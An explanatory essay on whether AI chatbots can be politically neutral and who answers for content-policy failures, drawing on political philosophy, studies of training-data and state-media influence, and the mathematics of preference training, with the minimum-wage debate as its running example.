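# Value-neutrality of AI chatbots and responsibility for content-policy failures

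## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what neutrality could mean

An AI chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types or says to it. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI. People ask them political and moral questions as well as requesting recipes and computer code, and the companies often promise that the answers take no side. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on how Americans see bias in these systems, Anthropic and OpenAI released studies within weeks of each other meant to show that their models have no ideological bias, and Musk vowed to make Grok "politically neutral". These companies are claiming value-neutrality, which means not favouring one moral or political outlook over another. Whether a chatbot can be value-neutral, and who is responsible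 for the harm when a company gets its chatbot badly wrong, both depend on how the chatbot produces its answers.

Whether the minimum wage should be raised is an ordinary and current political question that can illustrate how a chatbot produces an answer. In November 2026, days after the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress, their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, called for an increase, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"*. Stanford University researchers have also asked 24 AI models whether the federal minimum should rise significantly or stay where it is, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*.

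### From training text to screen

A chatbot is built on a large language model, an enormous set of numbers used to calculate how likely each possible word or part of a word is to come next in a text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The choice is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model with no political lean on average may still lean in a particular reply.

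Developers shape the probabilities behind the minimum-wage answer in stages, rather than writing it in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes these stages in order. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. On wages, the collection presumably includes statutes, economics papers, union leaflets, newspaper columns and many forum arguments. The developer decides which sources to include and which material to filter out. The result is a "base model", which can continue a text in the style of any of these sources but has no settled habit of answering questions. Given our minimum-wage question, it might produce an editorial or five similar questions.

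Fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining, changes how the model habitually responds. Staff and contractors prepare sample exchanges, increasingly with the help of machine-generated text, and the developer decides whether a good reply to a political question gives a verdict, makes a case for each side, or politely refuses. Preference training then rewards the answers that people or other models rate more highly. A reward model learns from those ratings to score answers, which lets the developer apply them to far more answers than people could read. Decisions at this stage are split between the company, which hires the raters and writes their instructions, and the raters, who have to choose between, for example, two answers about the minimum wage.

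A chatbot combines a model with other software. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's message. Fisher and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it to tell its models to avoid subjective political questions. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model can write its own instructions, so a payroll firm's assistant and ChatGPT may handle the wage question quite differently even if they use the same model. Web search adds current pages to the text the model works from, which allows an answer to include last week's news. The developer decides when to search and which sources to prefer. The output filter is a separate program that blocks or replaces an answer after the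 model has written it, and the developer chooses what it blocks. A reply about wages will seldom trigger the filter, because such filters look for content like threats and abuse, and the moderation tools that Fisher and colleagues reviewed were poor at scoring political bias.

The user also influences the answer. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested models in role-play scenarios with four stages of rising pressure. In a scenario about a higher minimum wage, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 began neutral. When pressed further, it gave more weight to the principle of a living wage, with a proviso for the shop owner who has to pay it. Such shifts were modest overall (the average maximum variance across stages was 3.63 on a 20-point scale), but a test of only the first reply would have missed this one.

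### Three kinds of question

A good answer to "Should the minimum wage be raised?" has to break the question into parts, some of which are settled fact. According to Stanton's figures, the US federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009 and applies in 20 states, while Washington has the highest state minimum at $17.13. A chatbot can state these facts and correct people who get them wrong. Jeffries complained that the wage had not gone up in 20 years, when the true figure is 17, and a chatbot can point this out without taking a side against the Democrats. Choosing which facts to include and emphasize is harder to do neutrally. Fisher and colleagues observe that simply stating what share of a budget now goes to schools may come across as endorsing that share. Likewise, a reply could accurately open with either the 17 years without a federal increase or Washington's $17.13, but the two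 openings would steer readers toward different conclusions.

Other parts are matters of fact on which the experts disagree, such as the effect on employment. In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage for workers at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that after two years employment in these restaurants was about 3.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same two government data sets and found an effect close to zero. Dube measures the effect as an "own-wage elasticity", the percentage change in employment for each one percent rise in pay. A conventional comparison gives −0.19, but the figure shrinks to −0.04 when Dube reweights the comparison group so that its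 earlier path matches California's. With fast-food pay up by about 7 percent, those elasticities imply job losses of roughly 1.3 percent and 0.3 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison group, which is a technical matter and not a political one. A third study, by Michael Reich of the University of California at Berkeley, found no loss of jobs and a price rise of about 1.5 percent, or six cents on a $4 item, as Fortune (2026) reported. To answer honestly, a chatbot would give the range of estimates and explain why they differ.

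Even if economists agreed on the effects of raising the minimum wage, whether to raise it would remain open, because it is a question of value. The economist Alex Tabarrok took one estimate that the California law had cut fast-food employment by 2.7 percent and another that it had raised restaurant prices by 3.3 percent, and did not see "a big win for workers". A reply in The Sling, a site on economics and competition policy, accepted the employment figure but drew the opposite conclusion, that 97.3 percent of the affected workers had gained. City Journal objects to this kind of calculation because unemployment does social and psychological harm that nobody can easily weigh in dollars against other people's higher pay. More data would not settle how much a large loss to a few should count against a modest gain to many. A contested question, then, is one on which informed people disagree because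 their values differ, and not only because the facts are unclear. Whether to raise the minimum wage is such a question, although much of any answer to it is not contested.

### Neutrality of intent, procedure and effect

Philosophers worked out what neutrality might mean for the state long before chatbots existed. On the scheme in Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), one can look for neutrality in a state's intentions in adopting a policy, in the policy itself, or in the effects the policy can be expected to have. Fisher and colleagues argue that such principles carry over to private actors like AI developers, and the translation is fairly direct.

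Neutrality of intent requires that a developer neither try to make one outlook more or less successful nor base its rules on a judgement that one outlook is better. Neutrality of procedure requires that the chatbot handle matching requests from opposing sides in an equivalent way. Patten calls this "neutrality of treatment". Some philosophers use "procedure" for the justification behind a policy, so the word is ambiguous. Neutrality of effect requires that the answers, taken together, leave no outlook stronger or weaker against its rivals than it would be under some suitable baseline.

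An answer can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. A developer might have no wish to influence wage policy, but its raters might happen to reward warm, confident writing about low-paid workers and mark down the same tone on behalf of employers. The chatbot might then write 800 fluent words when asked for an essay in favour of a wage increase, but only 400 words, with warnings, when asked for one against. The procedure is not neutral, even though the developer's intent was. Patten's parallel is a government that establishes one religion only because it expects social benefits, with no view on whether the religion is true. The government's motive favours no faith, but its policy gives one church a privilege that the others lack.

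Even if the developer fixes this so that the two essays match in length, quality and caveats, the answer can still fail to be neutral in its effect. Stanton cites an August YouGov poll in which 68 percent of Americans supported a $15 minimum wage. For simplicity, count everyone else as an opponent. If a perfectly balanced answer persuaded one in ten readers on each side to switch, supporters would lose 6.8 points and gain 3.2, so support would fall to 64.4 percent even though the answer treated both sides equally. Patten gives the example of a town that opens a public field to all team sports on equal terms. The softball players get their games, but there are too few cricketers to form a team.

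The reverse can also happen. A company might instruct its model to promote the increase, but so clumsily that readers dismiss what it says and nobody changes their mind. Hardly anyone would call that chatbot neutral, even though its effect was.

Effects matter because they can be large. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report an experiment from August 2025 in which some participants chatted with a model instructed to argue against a $15 minimum wage, while others saw a video unrelated to politics or a blank page. The typical chat lasted seven turns. On average, the chats moved opinion against the increase by 13.6 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a human campaign advertisement, a figure the researchers adjusted from an earlier experiment. They gave four models the same prompts, and the shift ranged from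 11.7 points for GPT-4.1 to 15.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, so identical instructions do not guarantee identical effects. However, these models were instructed to persuade, and the researchers asked for opinions straight after the chat. A plain answer to a plain question probably has a smaller effect on someone's views a month later.

Procedure is the easiest of the three standards to check from outside, since anyone can send a chatbot matching requests and compare the results. Intent is mostly hidden. Effect needs a baseline, and it is not obvious whether an answer's influence should be compared with that of silence, a newspaper article or a talk with a friend. The philosopher John Rawls, whose distinctions *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies to AI, thought neutrality of effect was impossible even for a state.

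### Content policies, updates and failures

A content policy is the set of rules a company applies to what its chatbot may produce. Its central part is usually the behaviour rules, a document in which the developer sets out how its model should act. OpenAI's version is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that it contains hard rules that users cannot override and defaults that they can. Objectivity, which OpenAI elsewhere describes as avoiding "steering users with an agenda", is a default, so the model breaks no rule if it writes a one-sided essay on the minimum wage for a user who explicitly asks for one. The Model Spec covers only the model, and the wider product also has usage policies, monitoring and filters. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI says that publishing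 it helps outsiders tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

A content-policy failure is harmful output that broke the developer's stated rules, or that the rules wrongly allowed. Suppose a chatbot tells a worker in Spokane, where Washington's minimum wage of $17.13 an hour applies, that her employer owes her only the federal $7.25. The answer could cost her money, and it breaks any rule that requires accuracy. Or suppose the rules don't cover employment law, and the chatbot drafts a notice for an employer who wants to persuade staff to give up wages the law guarantees them. The model has followed its rules, but the rules are at fault. The first case calls for better training or testing, and the second for a different policy. Political slant, a tendency of answers to favour one side, is a failure in this sense only when the output does harm.

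Many of the worst failures on record followed an update, a change the developer made after release, such as further fine-tuning, a new source of facts or a few edited lines in the system prompt. ChatGPT and Grok run on their companies' computers, where each chatbot's users share a model and standing instructions. When the company replaces either, the next answer changes for every user it has moved to the new version, usually without their noticing. Models that people download and run themselves, however, stay as they were. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts a case from July 2025. Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the reply idiotic and promised a fix in the morning, and the next day a new version answered the same question with low birth rates. This was a change of opinion and hurt nobody directly,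 unlike the antisemitic posts Grok produced the same month, but it shows how quickly a chatbot's answers to the public can change after one executive objects.

Outsiders usually have to infer such changes by repeating the same questions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 16 million election-related answers and found that the traits chatbots associated with particular candidates shifted over time (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). A shift alone does not identify its cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, public knowledge of how companies build and test their most advanced models is limited.

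Neutrality and responsibility are connected through the choices people make when designing a chatbot. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) describes "countless decisions" about data and how the system should respond. Some of the results are unintended. OpenAI concedes that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with its own rules, and that no training covers every situation a model will encounter. A developer may therefore truthfully say that no employee wrote the offending sentence. But people at the company chose the data, approved the rules, decided what tests an update had to pass and released it, and a user, a regulator or a court can ask them to answer for those choices.

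## Whether a system built on choices can be neutral

People choose the data, raters, rules and filters behind a chatbot, which may seem to show that its answers can't be neutral. Fisher and colleagues defend that conclusion in a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, giving two arguments of quite different strength that political neutrality is impossible. The first is theoretical and would apply equally to a newspaper, a judge or a chatbot with flawless engineering. The second is technical and concerns current language models.

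### The theoretical argument

The theoretical argument starts from the paradox that calling for neutrality is itself taking a stand, because neutrality rests on values like tolerance and civility, which some outlooks reject. For example, a state that treats all religions alike has rejected the view of a believer who thinks it should enforce the one true religion. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry on the general point: "There is no neutral justification for neutral political justification."

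Defenders of neutrality have known of this objection for decades. In Rawls's version of neutrality, the state does nothing *intended* to favour one "comprehensive doctrine", a person's whole view of right and wrong and of what makes a life good, over another. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point already contained a liberal, individualistic idea of the good life. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls set out to rebut the charge that such a theory is "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism".

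Patten has a simpler solution, which treats neutrality as a "downstream" value that people adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which is also neutral. Its motive favors Sweden, but it still treats Denmark and Norway the same. A developer could likewise admit that it values people's freedom to make up their own minds, and promise neutrality only among outlooks that leave others the same freedom. Fisher and colleagues concede something close to this near the end of their paper, saying that neutrality in justifying political principles may be possible for people who accept that it depends on values such as tolerance. The paradox therefore rules out only a claim to stand outside all values, and a company doesn't need to make that claim.

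Taking the political centre doesn't make a chatbot neutral either, since moderate views are also positions. Iwasa makes a related point with numbers, which can be applied to the minimum wage. Suppose one reader wants the federal minimum to stay at $7.25 and another wants $17.25. A chatbot that recommends $12.25 is $5 away from each. If a third reader wants exactly $12.25, the recommendation matches her preference but is still $5 away from the others, and no figure is equally far from all three. With millions of readers, an equidistant figure almost never exists. The distances become more nearly equal, in proportion, only if the chatbot recommends a figure far from what every reader wants, such as $1,000, which is about as far from one reader's preference as from another's.

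This is a good argument against splitting the difference and calling the result neutral. But Iwasa is writing about a state, which has to settle on one policy. A chatbot can explain the case for each wage figure without recommending one, although its developer must then decide which figures are worth including.

A company might instead have its chatbot refuse political questions altogether. Fisher and colleagues reply that inaction implicitly favours the stronger side. Iwasa illustrates this with Alan Montefiore's story of a father whose two children each want his support in a quarrel. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher whose *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) Iwasa defends, took neutrality to mean helping or hindering the parties to an equal degree. The father is neutral by that definition, so the story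 shows that neutrality can be unfair to the weaker side, but not that it is impossible.

Raz's more troubling example is Uruguay, which had no relations with either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied a commodity useful to both countries but scarce in only one. If withholding it counts as a hindrance, neutrality obliges Uruguay to start shipping it to the country that is short. Yet most people would say that a neutral country must not start such shipments during a war. The verdict depends on the baseline, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. Wojciech Sadurski answered that the warring parties' rational expectations supply the baseline, and neither party had counted on Uruguay. Iwasa objects that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions.

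Sadurski's answer may work better for a chatbot than for a war, because a company can announce in advance what its product will decline to discuss, and everyone can plan accordingly. But an announcement doesn't help people who have nowhere else to ask. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a refusal that keeps a minority group from learning its rights. If a chatbot refused every question about wages, an employer with a lawyer would hardly notice, but a worker in Spokane might never learn that Washington's minimum wage is $17.13.

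The last step in the theoretical argument is that nobody can confirm that a system is neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and no outsider can fully discern a developer's intentions. Both points are true, but a system could still be neutral without anyone being able to confirm it. Similarly, a judge can be impartial even though nobody can see into the judge's mind. Fisher and colleagues also consider only intent and consequences at this step. They leave out neutrality of procedure, which is the easiest kind to check from outside.

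### The technical argument

The technical argument against neutrality is that developers train models on text and ratings from people with biases, often unconscious ones, and that the models pick these up. The evidence on how much they pick up from training data is mixed. Fisher and colleagues also point to random variation between replies.

Their wording here is weaker than their title. They report that some researchers consider neutrality "currently" impossible, note that recent methods have reduced bias along certain dimensions, and describe removing it completely as an unsolved research challenge, which leaves open the possibility of a solution.

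Random variation is also a poor example of favouring a side. If 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the minimum wage, and 500 replies tilt slightly towards an increase and 500 slightly against, each reader has some reason to complain. But the chatbot favours neither side, just as a fair coin doesn't favour heads when it lands heads. If 900 of the replies tilted the same way, the chatbot would have a real political slant.

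### Value judgements in answers about fact

A company could promise that its chatbot will avoid opinions and stick to the facts. Philosophers of science tried something similar after the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* how they separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification" and allowed only reason and evidence in the latter. By the 1950s, other philosophers were finding values in justification too.

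Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) is the classic statement of what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who certifies that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs far more confidence than someone who certifies a batch of belt buckles. The risk is called "inductive" because the conclusion goes beyond the evidence and may turn out false.

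A little decision theory makes the argument exact. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *a* the cost of asserting it if it is false, and *w* the cost of withholding it if it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. Asserting the claim then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and withholding it has an expected cost of *pw*. Asserting is the cheaper option when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pw*, which rearranges to

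*p* > *a*/(*a* + *w*).

Two developers can agree on the evidence and still build chatbots that give different answers. In a hypothetical case, a fair reading of the studies makes it 70 percent likely that California's $20 wage reduced fast-food employment. One developer thinks a false alarm about lost jobs would do four times as much harm as a missed warning, so the chatbot should assert the claim only if its probability is above 4/5, or 0.8. At 0.7 it should withhold the claim, because asserting it has an expected harm of 1.2 (0.3 × 4), against 0.7 (0.7 × 1) for withholding it. The other developer thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. The expected harm is then 0.3 for asserting the claim and 0.7 for withholding it, so this developer's chatbot should assert it.

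The weights given to the two errors are also unlikely to be politically neutral. Someone who worries most about low pay will most want to avoid a false alarm, because it might stop a pay rise that would have done no damage. Someone who worries most about unemployment will most want to avoid a missed warning. A contested question can therefore influence the answer to a factual one.

Philosophers disagree about how far the argument extends. Wavell accepts it for hypotheses that people put to social or medical use, but not for those that scientists accept purely to advance knowledge. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's reasoning, but gives a new argument for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise policy makers. Neither restriction does much to exempt chatbots from the argument, because people ask them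 questions in order to act on the answers, which makes a chatbot more like the adviser than the researcher. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, thinks Douglas's point that scientists must consider the impact of their authoritative statements applies at least as strongly to machine learning, because the effects of a program's judgements can spread much further than those of one scientist's.

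A chatbot might try to stay neutral by reporting the probability and leaving the rest to the reader. Rudner anticipated this proposal and objected that stating that the probability is 0.7 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.7, which may also be wrong. Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that assigning a probability does not mean accepting a hypothesis. Johnson leaves open whether a computer might come closer than any human scientist to an ideal reasoner who only holds probabilities, but points out that most programs also classify things and make decisions. Readers also tend to treat a number as a verdict. US courts use a program called COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and Johnson cites studies in which scores of this kind swayed judges' rulings.

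For a chatbot, reporting the probability seems to work in part. An answer that gives the range of estimates and the reasons for it leaves much of the weighing to the reader, and a probability that is a few points off usually does less harm than a flat assertion that turns out to be false. But the developer still has to decide when an estimate is good enough to include and when a claim, such as that Washington's minimum wage is $17.13, is certain enough to state without one.

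### From value-laden choices to partial answers

Johnson goes further than Rudner, arguing that even a superhuman engineer, immune to profit and ambition, could not build a value-free algorithm. One reason is inductive risk. Another is that any finite set of data fits many different conclusions, so a program that learns from data needs extra assumptions, such as a preference for simple patterns. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that social values come in with these assumptions, even when they look purely technical. For example, US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 at the same recommended dose for men and women. A single dose was simpler, but it took twenty years for research to show that women were taking nearly twice what they should, which left many unfit to drive the next morning.

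In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg finds some of this reasoning "too quick", because engineers often have good reasons for their assumptions that concern only getting the right answer. For example, the designers of an early program for reading handwritten digits restricted its structure to fit what they already knew about recognizing shapes. Sterkenburg still agrees that other considerations always enter, if only because some methods are easier to compute than others. He does not examine inductive risk, which he describes as generally taken to be the strongest argument on Johnson's side.

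He also warns against defining "value-laden" too broadly to be interesting. If a choice is value-laden whenever someone's values helped cause it, then all of science is value-laden, because someone had to care enough to begin. Rudner had likewise thought that scientists' choice of which problems to study was far too weak a basis for arguing that they make value judgements.

Even if Johnson is right that values shape every part of the design, it doesn't follow that the answers are partial. A developer who gives up some accuracy for speed has made a value judgement with no evident bearing on the minimum wage. Even the thresholds for asserting a claim need not favour anyone. A developer might require a probability of 0.8 for every claim about the effects of a wage law, whether the claim is about lost jobs or higher incomes. That puts caution ahead of informativeness, which is a value judgement,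 but it holds both sides to the same rule. If the developer instead requires 0.8 for lost jobs and only 0.5 for higher incomes, the chatbot will report a gain that is 70 percent likely and leave out an equally likely loss. The answer would then be slanted, even though every sentence in it might pass a fact-check.

To show that a chatbot is partial, one has to compare how it treats the two sides, not just find values in its design. The developer can still be criticised, because treating all mistakes as equally serious is itself a judgement that some people will reject. If one kind of mistake does more harm, unequal thresholds may be right, but the developer should say so and defend the weight it gives each kind of mistake.

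Some philosophers have tried to defend neutrality by denying that tools contain values. Heyndels observes that explicit defences of this view are hard to find, with the clear exception of Joseph Pitt's 2014 article "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Pitt grants that people build things for a purpose and that their decisions always involve values. But he understands values as what motivates people to act, and he sees no empirical way to identify a value in an object.

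Pitt may be right that objects have no values, but his view does little to support a company's promise of neutral answers. A leaflet arguing for a higher minimum wage has no motives, but its text still favors one side. Similarly, ChatGPT could lack values in Pitt's sense and still write better essays for one party than for the other. And if only people have values, then questions about a slanted chatbot have to go to the people who built it and those who use it.

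### Neutrality by degrees, and reasons to want it

Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight techniques for approximating it. But on Iwasa's reading, Raz argued that the state can neither achieve neutrality nor even approximate it, and Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, presents him as a liberal who thought the state should promote the good of its subjects.

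One can accept Raz's remark without the rest of his philosophy, but only after choosing a baseline for neutrality. If the baseline is equal treatment of matching requests, a chatbot that writes 800 words for a wage increase and 750 against is closer to neutral than one that writes 800 for and 400 against. If the baseline is the effect on opinion, the ranking might be reversed.

Johnson describes a similar clash in the debate over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of the program and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate it did white defendants. Researchers then identified three reasonable standards of fairness between groups (equal accuracy, equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of missed cases) and proved that a program cannot, in general, meet all three. Which standard matters most is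 a moral question, so a company that reports a high score for neutrality should say which one it used.

Measured against a clear standard, chatbots can differ widely in how neutral they are. Fisher and colleagues put 3,000 requests for political opinions to several models current in early 2025. GPT-4o set out a range of reasonable views in 99.3 percent of its replies, while Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side in 8.1 percent and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 20.8 percent. The figures are rough, since GPT-4o itself classified the replies and a small human check reached only 75 percent agreement. Still, a gap that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that all chatbots are equally biased because all of them involve choices.

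Whether neutrality is worth pursuing is a separate question. Fisher and colleagues give moral, epistemic and practical reasons to pursue it. They argue that neutrality respects people's right to decide for themselves, suits questions on which reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure who is right, and is already the norm in institutions that serve the public, such as universities and the news media. The first reason seems the strongest, given how far a short chat with a model instructed to persuade can shift people's opinions on the minimum wage.

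The objections to neutrality vary in strength. People prefer models that reinforce their own views, but this is better evidence of what will sell than of what is good for them. Companies have free-speech rights, at least in the United States, but a right to take sides is not a reason to do so. More practically, an answer that covers every viewpoint may overwhelm the reader, and one that avoids taking a side may look like censorship. The most serious objection is that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so a developer who insists on equal treatment may end up including falsehoods.

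Patten's account helps here because it makes neutrality a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh. But the account is about governments, and Patten says their reason for neutrality does not apply in the same way to individuals. A company with hundreds of millions of users falls somewhere in between, and if it has publicly promised neutrality, it has a further reason to be neutral. Such a promise can't sensibly extend to matters of plain fact. If one party's supporters keep insisting that the federal minimum wage is already $15, a chatbot should correct them every time, even if it corrects that party far more often than its rivals.

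## How training data and human ratings shape a chatbot's views

DeepSeek's R1 took sides much more often than GPT-4o in Fisher and colleagues' test, probably partly because the two developers collected different training text and then rewarded different answers.

### Choosing the text

Most pretraining text comes from the open web, which includes spam and abuse as well as journalism and scholarship, so developers filter it. One early method was the word blocklist. When Google researchers built C4, a large collection of English web pages, they removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally made to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It included "sex" and "porn" as well as racial and homophobic slurs. Such a filter can remove a clinic's advice on sexual health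 along with pornography, and posts by people using a slur about themselves along with abuse. The study found that it disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities.

Many developers now use "quality" classifiers, programs that learn to separate good text from bad using examples people have chosen. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training data, describes the filter for Google's PaLM model, which took Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to) as good text and ordinary web pages as bad. Such a filter would probably score a shopkeeper's angry post about payroll costs or a fast-food worker's post about the rent below an encyclopedia article on wages. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work finding that these classifiers may discard good writing in dialect,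 colloquial language and the speech of particular social groups.

A classifier can also learn a preference that nobody chose. In one experiment in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the good examples were shorter than the ordinary ones, and the classifier learned to use length as a sign of quality. Dropping the longest good examples didn't remove the bias, which went away only when the researchers also picked ordinary documents of similar length.

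Filters meant to remove harmful content from training text can differ widely in how much they remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that classifiers removed less than 1 percent of sentences, while methods based on similarity between documents removed between 11.2 and 44.6 percent. Quality filters left most of the toxic sentences in, though developers might expect them to catch abuse.

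Some filtering is openly political. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, apply extra filters to Russian-language text to reduce Russian state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian law suppresses dissent on certain topics, such as LGBT rights, so the text that remains online reflects censorship rather than real consensus. Singling out one language is not procedurally neutral, but training without the extra filters would hardly be neutral either, because Russian censorship would then shape what the model learns. The developers have at least disclosed what they did and why.

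### What the text does to the answers

Governments also influence training data by publishing a great deal of free text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, puts state media's share of all Uyghur web data as high as 17.8 percent.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training collection, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with such text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked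 official domains would miss most of them.

The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had been trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general web text. They then gave each version the same standard fine-tuning in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets shifted answers in the same direction, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

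Because only the text differed, this is strong evidence that text alone can change a model's stance. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models. Companies keep the training of those models largely secret, so the evidence about them is indirect. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 other countries, commercial models' answers in the national language tended to be more pro-government where the press was less free.

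The evidence on left and right in Western politics is only correlational. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open models and used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of pretraining documents leaned either way. Every collection had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with 1.66 to 2.55 times as many in pretraining text and 4.46 and 6.28 times as many in two fine-tuning sets. The labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

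Ceron and colleagues also scored the training text and the models on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that changing the text would change the model's stances. But the results suggest that ordinary filtering has little influence on political direction, since four pretraining collections that were curated differently had very similar stances (an average correlation of 0.96).

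### How ratings become rewards

In preference training, the reward model usually has to turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores. The raters need not be employees: OpenAI has also used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down of ChatGPT's users. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still describes as widely used. If answers A and B have rewards *r*A and *r*B, then

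P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

If the rewards are equal, the probability that a rater prefers A is one half, and it rises as A's reward increases relative to B's. Suppose A favours raising the minimum wage, B opposes it, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. Setting the left side to 0.6 gives exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)) = 0.4/0.6, so the gap in reward is ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn high rewards, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Its size is a weight, β, multiplied by a standard measure of the distance between the new probabilities and the old ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the known solution to this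 problem. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(*r*/β).

If A and B were equally likely before training, the old probabilities cancel, and the ratio of A to B after training is exp(0.405/β). With β = 0.1, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. So although raters split 60–40, the chatbot gives A about 98 percent of the time and B about 2 percent. The result depends heavily on the weight, as the table shows for answers that began equally likely.

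| Penalty weight β | Output share of the majority's answer, raters split 51–49 | Output share, raters split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row shows what *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse". Without a penalty, the best strategy is always to give the top-scoring answer, however narrow its lead. There is some sign of this in practice. Xiao and colleagues cite *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), in which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with public opinion polls and found that models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of more than 99 percent.

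The output matches the raters' split only if the weight is exactly 1 and the original model was equally likely to give either answer. If the original model gave A only 20 percent of the time, then 60 percent support from raters and a weight of 1 would raise that to 27 percent. If the original model never gave A, no reward could produce it. Pretraining can therefore still affect the chatbot's answers even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which favors variety instead of closeness to the original model. In tests on two small models, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 percent.

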